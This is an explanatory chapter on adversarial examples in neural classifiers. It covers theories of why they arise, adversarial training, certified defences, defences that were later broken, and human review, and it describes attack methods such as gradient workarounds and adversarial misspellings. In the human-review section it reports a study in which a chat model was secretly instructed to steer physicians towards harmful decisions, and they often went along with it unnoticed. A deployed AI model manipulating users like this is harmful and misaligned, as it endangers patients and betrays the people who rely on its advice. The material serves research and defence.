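Faint noise rarely changes how people label pictures, but it can make an ordinary network mislabel every one. The linear argument explains how thousands of tiny changes add up to a large one, but not why a network gives weight to such faint patterns or why noise computed on one network so often causes errors in another. Researchers have offered several explanations, with different implications for how much a defence could achieve.

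### Patterns that predict the label

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue that adversarial noise works because it contains useful information. Training rewards a network for using any pattern that predicts the label, and a faint texture that nobody notices may predict "cat" about as well as ears do.

They use "feature" for any function f that turns a picture into a number. With two categories, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

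average of y · f(x) > 0,

and robust if it remains useful after the attacker has changed the picture in the most damaging way:

average of [ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a model classify ordinary photographs, but an attacker can reverse it with a change too small for people to care about.

To test whether networks really use such features, Ilyas and colleagues did the following with the small photographs of CIFAR-10:

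1. They trained an ordinary network.
2. They picked a wrong label for each training picture, such as "frog" for a dog.
3. They added faint noise that made the network output the wrong label.
4. They saved the altered picture under that wrong label, so that the whole collection looked mislabelled to a person.
5. They trained a new network on this collection and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

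If the noise contained no useful information, the new network should have scored no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With random wrong labels, it scored 63.3%. In another version, every picture in a category got the same wrong label, so all dogs were labelled "frog". A network that learned from the visible animals would then call real dogs frogs and score close to zero, but the new network scored 43.7%. Normal training gave 95.3%. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment and reported 62.0% when the labels were random and 33.4% when each category had one wrong label.

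This would also explain transfer attacks, since networks trained on similar photographs would learn similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled pictures. The designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by noise from the original network.

### Objections to the experiment

The noise might have contained faint traces of visible cues, such as a frog's green. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked this by training a simple model that could use only robust features. The model reached 23.5% on the version with random labels, so visible cues explain part of that result. It reached 6.8% on the version with fixed labels, which is worse than guessing, so the 43.7% on that version is the sounder evidence.

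Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing for another network to learn. His attack looks for noise that fools one network while ten others still give the right answer. This noise fooled its target 98.6% of the time but a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time, whereas noise from ordinary projected gradient descent fooled the newly trained network 52.1% of the time. When he repeated the relabelling experiment with his noise, the network trained on the relabelled images scored 2.5% on ordinary photographs, compared with 23.7% when the noise came from projected gradient descent.

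Nakkiran also trained a network to tell almost black pictures from almost white ones, with a tenth of the labels wrong. A simple classifier could withstand changes of up to 0.9 on this task, but changes of 0.01 fooled the network on almost every test picture. The network was robust after one pass through the data and became fragile as it learned to reproduce the wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed that non-robust features cause every adversarial example.

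Crawford and colleagues measured how common each cause is. They trained four more copies of the target network and checked whether the noise affected those too. If it barely did, the attack had exploited a quirk of one network. Such quirks mattered mostly for very faint noise, accounting for 64% of successful attacks with a budget of 1 step out of 255, 40% at 3 steps, 15% at 5 steps and 0.2% at 8 steps, the usual budget.

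*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) raises a different objection, about how useful the patterns are. Li and colleagues trained networks by four methods on pictures that contained only non-robust features, then divided their accuracy by that of networks trained on normal photographs. For the least successful method, the ratio on CIFAR-10 was 0.31, compared with 0.79 for pictures that contained only robust features. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one way of training. But they had extracted the features from a network trained with labels, so the pictures may have lacked the patterns that other methods use.

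The patterns may also be less strange than they look. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people recognize, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers.

### How much space a category takes up

Other explanations start from geometry. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 colour values, so it is a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how much of that space a network confidently calls "cat". They started from random noise, followed the gradient until the network was over 90% confident, and repeated this many times. They then counted the directions in which the resulting pictures varied:

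d = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance in one direction. If the pictures vary equally in 20 directions and not at all in the others, d is 20.

For an ordinary network, d was about 3,060, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. Almost all of the pictures the network classified as "cat" looked like noise to people. If the region that the network classifies as "cat" extends in nearly every direction, a photograph of a dog will always be close to some part of it. In a simplified model with ellipsoidal regions, the average squared distance from a random point to the region falls from about 500 to about 50 as d rises from very low to 3,072.

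This explanation predicts that robust networks have smaller regions. Salvatore and colleagues tested 18 networks and found that d fell as robustness rose, to about 250 for the most robust. Some of those networks' "dog" and "horse" pictures began to look like dogs and horses.

The method itself may produce part of this result. Each search starts from noise, which varies in all 3,072 directions, and stops as soon as the network is confident. If a network is easy to fool, the search stops close to where it started, and the resulting pictures vary almost as much as the noise did. A high d may therefore be another sign of the network's fragility rather than its cause.

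### Many features on the same neurons

Two papers from 2025 look for the cause inside the network. Networks often represent a concept such as "fur" as a direction in the activity of many neurons. A network with more concepts than neurons cannot keep all these directions at right angles, so they overlap. Researchers call this superposition. When the network reads off how strongly concept j is present, it gets

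aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ),

where aⱼ is the true strength of concept j, vⱼ is its direction, and the sum runs over all the other concepts. An ordinary photograph contains few concepts, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many concepts slightly. If "gibbon" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 other concepts, raising each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for "gibbon".

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, makes networks easier to attack. They used tiny networks that had to pass 100 features through 20 neurons. Networks that represented more features were generally easier to attack, and adversarial training made them represent fewer. In a real image network, images altered by a many-step attack activated 2.8 times as many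 features in the last layer as unaltered images did. Gorton and Lewis could not control superposition in a real network, so they could not test whether it causes the weakness there.

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) gave a tiny network as many neurons as categories, so its features no longer overlapped. A thousand attacks on it produced no adversarial examples. They also varied the training data to control how similar the feature arrangements were in separately trained networks. Attacks transferred between networks 5% of the time when the arrangements differed and 98% when they nearly matched.

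The effect was weaker in realistic classifiers. When Stevinson and colleagues passed the ten CIFAR-10 categories through a layer of two neurons, the overlaps predicted how the noise would affect categories the attack wasn't targeting, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten neurons, the correlation was only 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient to make a network vulnerable, but not necessary.

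### Where the explanations conflict

If the weakness comes from the data, training on pictures that contain only robust features should produce a robust network. Ilyas and colleagues made such pictures with the help of an adversarially trained network and reported that ordinary training on them gave considerable robustness. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the resulting network correctly classified 42.2% of pictures at a budget of 3 steps but only 2.0% at 8 steps, compared with 83.2% and 61.6% for the adversarially trained network.

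Crawford and colleagues found that the new network formed non-robust features from the robust pictures. This result fits superposition better than it fits the original theory, because under superposition the same pattern can be robust or fragile depending on how a network stores it. But the strongest evidence for superposition comes from tiny networks trained on artificial data with no misleading textures, so it cannot show that real data are harmless.

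The theories also disagree about whether a network must give something up to become robust. Gorton and Lewis suggest that if superposition is the main cause, a robust network has to lose some of its capacity. Ilyas and colleagues describe an artificial case in which a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, although ordinary training doesn't produce one. The most useful finding for someone building a defence is that attacks at the usual budget exploit patterns that many networks share, so repairing the quirks of one network or averaging several will not stop them.

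### Adversarial training

Adversarial training discourages a network from using fragile patterns. Ordinary training looks for the parameters θ with the lowest average loss. Adversarial training looks for those with the lowest average loss under the worst allowed change:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ].

The maximum is the attacker's problem and the minimum is the engineer's. Nobody can solve the attacker's problem exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it:

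1. Take a batch of training pictures.
2. Run projected gradient descent against the current network to find damaging noise for each picture.
3. Compute the loss on the altered pictures, using the correct labels.
4. Change the parameters slightly to lower that loss.
5. Go on to the next batch, and compute new noise, because the network has changed.

With seven rounds of attack per picture, training takes about eight times as much computation as usual.

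A linear model illustrates how adversarial training makes models ignore faint patterns. Suppose a colour value averages 0.01 above the midpoint in pictures of cats and 0.01 below it in pictures of dogs. With weight w, it adds 0.01 · |w| on average to the score for the correct label, but an attacker with ε = 0.03 can subtract 0.03 · |w|. The net effect is negative, so training reduces the weight to zero. The model loses a clue that helped it classify unaltered pictures, which is one reason robust models are less accurate on them.

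In Crawford and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 0.7% to 61.6% at 8 steps but lowered ordinary accuracy from 94.1% to 87.8%. The protection did not extend far beyond the budget used in training, and accuracy under attack was 14.2% at 16 steps.

### The best results so far

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under a standard set of attacks. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, analysed all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard. The best CIFAR-10 model, by Amini and colleagues, correctly classifies 93.6% of unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attacks that can change each pixel value by up to 8 steps out of 255. None of the CIFAR-10 models in the analysis is newer than 2024. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks Bartoldson and colleagues' classifier first, with 73.7% accuracy under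 attack, and people made some of the same errors as that classifier.

The best model on the list still gets about a quarter of these tiny pictures wrong, even with only ten categories. The true error rate may be higher, since a better attack might fool the model on more pictures. For ImageNet's larger photographs, RobustBench allows only 4 steps, and the 30 models average 46.7% accuracy under attack.

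Papers on robust models seldom report the accuracy of a comparable ordinary model, so Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design. On average, the robust models were 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, 8.5 points on ImageNet and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred categories. The CIFAR figures are approximate because Bunzel often had to use a similar design rather than the same one. A hospital would have to weigh such a loss, which affects every patient, against attacks that may never happen.

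### Randomized smoothing and its certificate

Randomized smoothing is a defence with a proof of robustness (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019, *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*). It works with any classifier. The method adds strong random noise to many copies of a picture and outputs the category that the classifier chooses most often.

Suppose the classifier says "panda" for a share p of the noisy copies. If an attacker changes the picture by δ, the noisy copies shift by δ too, but most of the shifted cloud still overlaps with the old one. In the worst case, the share of "panda" falls to

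Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ ),

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. "Panda" keeps its majority as long as this is above one half, which means as long as

‖δ‖₂ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With colours on a scale from 0 to 1, σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58. No attack within that distance, known or not yet invented, can change the output.

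A radius of 0.58 is too small to cover even noise as faint as the panda's. Such noise changes all 150,528 values of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph by a single step out of 255, which gives a 2-norm of 388 / 255, or about 1.52. Certifying a radius of 1.52 at the same p would require noise with σ = 0.65, which obscures much of the picture and makes the classifier less accurate.

The certificate guarantees only that the output will stay the same, and that output may already be wrong. It doesn't cover a sticker or a rotation whose 2-norm exceeds the radius. It also has a small, known chance of error, because a computer can only estimate p, using thousands of noisy copies. Processing those copies slows each answer, which matters in a car.

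RobustBench accepts models with proofs but refers readers who are mainly interested in them to other work.

### Defences that failed

Most defences have not been proven to work, so confidence in them depends on how hard people have tried to break them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). Seven mainly made the gradient useless to an attacker but left the adversarial examples in place. The researchers broke six of these completely and the other partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not rely on obscuring the gradient.

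One way to spoil the gradient is to round every colour to a few levels before classifying the picture. A tiny change then usually has no effect on the rounded picture, so the gradient is zero, as it was with defensive distillation. An attacker can get round this by including the rounding when computing the output but not when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is approximate but good enough to follow. Other defences resize or shift the picture at random, so the gradient changes each time. The attacker can average it over many random draws, just as the turtle was designed by averaging over many views.

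Athalye and his co-authors also listed signs that a test of a defence is misleading: a one-step attack beats a many-step one, an attacker without access to the model does better than one with full access, or attacks allowed to make very large changes still don't succeed 100% of the time. They should, because an attacker allowed large enough changes can turn any picture plain grey.

Testing has since become stricter. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes current practice, which follows a checklist from Carlini and colleagues. Testers should design an attack for the particular defence, try several kinds of attack, and check that the search has run long enough. Many now use AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and fixes their settings so that defenders can't choose weak ones. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their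 own step size. A third searches for the smallest change that works. The fourth, Square Attack, changes random squares of the picture without using the gradient, so making the gradient useless doesn't stop it. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and found that the published robustness figures were often more than ten percentage points too high.

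No fixed test can reliably evaluate every new defence, so RobustBench also accepts results from attacks designed for a specific model and records the lowest accuracy to which any attack has reduced that model.

Purification is a defence that uses an image generator to clean up a picture before it is classified. It did well in tests for several years, but in 2025 Kassis and colleagues showed that earlier testers had computed the gradients incorrectly and had tested each altered picture with only one random clean-up, although a real attacker could submit it again. When they fixed both problems, most of the robustness disappeared.

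### Defences for words and codes

Correcting the spelling before the model reads the text would turn "hypertnesion" back into "hypertension" and undo most of Raja and Tuwani's attack. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019) tested this defence in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*. One well-chosen character edit cut a BERT classifier's accuracy on film reviews from 90.3% to 45.8%, and a program that recognized the intended words raised it to 75%. Clinical notes are harder to correct because "cbg" is a valid abbreviation, so a spelling program would probably not change it back to "cabg". An attacker can also look for misspellings that the program corrects to the wrong word.

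Synonyms need a different method because nothing is misspelled. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) starts with a list of allowed substitutes for each word, then computes, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that any combination of them could produce. If the correct label ranks first even with its lowest possible score, no combination of these substitutes can change the output.

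This is simplest for a program that adds up one score per word. Suppose it rates a patient as high-risk when the total is above 0. In the lumbago sentence, using invented scores, "abuse" contributes 2.0, "back pain" 1.0 and the rest −0.8, for a total of 2.2. If the lowest-scoring allowed substitutes contribute 1.2 and 0.3, the total can't fall below 0.7, so the rating must stay "high". If the list also allows "dependence", at 0.4, the total can fall to −0.1 and there is no certificate. Somebody therefore has to decide whether "dependence" belongs on the list, which is the same question about human judgement that the attack raised. In Jia and colleagues' tests on film reviews, a network trained with these limits kept 75% accuracy under attack, compared with 8% for an ordinary one.

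A third approach is to reword the text several times and check whether the model's answers agree. If an attack survives each rewording with probability 0.3, independently of the others, it would survive five rewordings only 0.2% of the time, so the answers would almost always disagree. But if each rewording of an honest message has a 5% chance of changing the answer, five rewordings would raise a false alarm for 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, of honest messages. Those numbers are also invented, but tone and style do change models' advice on ordinary messages, so false alarms would be a real problem. An attacker who knows about the check can also search for wording that survives it.

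A payer could check a claim's billing codes by running the same search an attacker would, scoring every set of codes close to the one on the claim. If accurate and equally complete descriptions of the same patient get different decisions, a person should review the claim. However, the payer would need the patient's record to know which sets are accurate, and it usually has only the claim.

Fraud detectors can also be built without negative weights, a defence that Fleshman, Raff and colleagues proposed for detecting spam and malicious software in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*. Adding something innocent then cannot lower the suspicion score. This would have stopped Dalvi's spammer from evading the filter by adding harmless words, and it would stop a clinic from hiding a false operation behind a harmless treatment. It does nothing against someone who removes or replaces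 the suspicious code.

### Human review

Adversarial perturbations, by definition, don't change human judgement, which suggests a simple safeguard. A person can judge the altered input without seeing the model's answer, and comparing the two answers should reveal the model's mistake. This safeguard doesn't depend on how the attacker computed the change.

Human review works only if the case reaches a person who has what they need to judge it. Many systems refer a case when the model is unsure, but the altered eye, chest and skin images made classifiers more confident, so this rule could miss them. An auditor who has only the billing codes cannot tell what a biller left out. A dermatologist looking at a borderline mole may not be sure enough to dispute the model's output, and checking the file against a digital fingerprint of the original would help more than a second look. A car has to react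 to a sign before anyone could review it.

The reviewer may also defer to the model. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (October 2026), Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues asked 225 physicians to make decisions about neurological intensive-care cases with the help of a chat model. They secretly instructed the model to steer the physicians towards correct choices in some cases and harmful ones in others. The physicians made harmful decisions 2% of the time with the helpful version and 49% with the harmful one. Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%, and experience gave no clear protection. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about it.

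This evidence is only indirect, because the model's arguments were meant to mislead the physicians and could be adapted to their replies, whereas a classifier fooled by noise gives one wrong answer without arguing for it. The figures also compare good advice with bad, so they don't show how the physicians would have done alone. The experiment is more relevant to chat models that read images, because these can justify a mistake at length, as GPT-4.1 did with an altered chest X-ray.

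Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the model's, and send disagreements to a second person. That protects them from the model's influence but gives up most of the time the model was supposed to save. Doing this for only a random sample would take less time. If a payer reviews 2% of claims this way, with the patient's record at hand, a single altered claim has a 98% chance of escaping review. If someone alters 100 claims, there is an 87% chance that a reviewer will see at least one of them.
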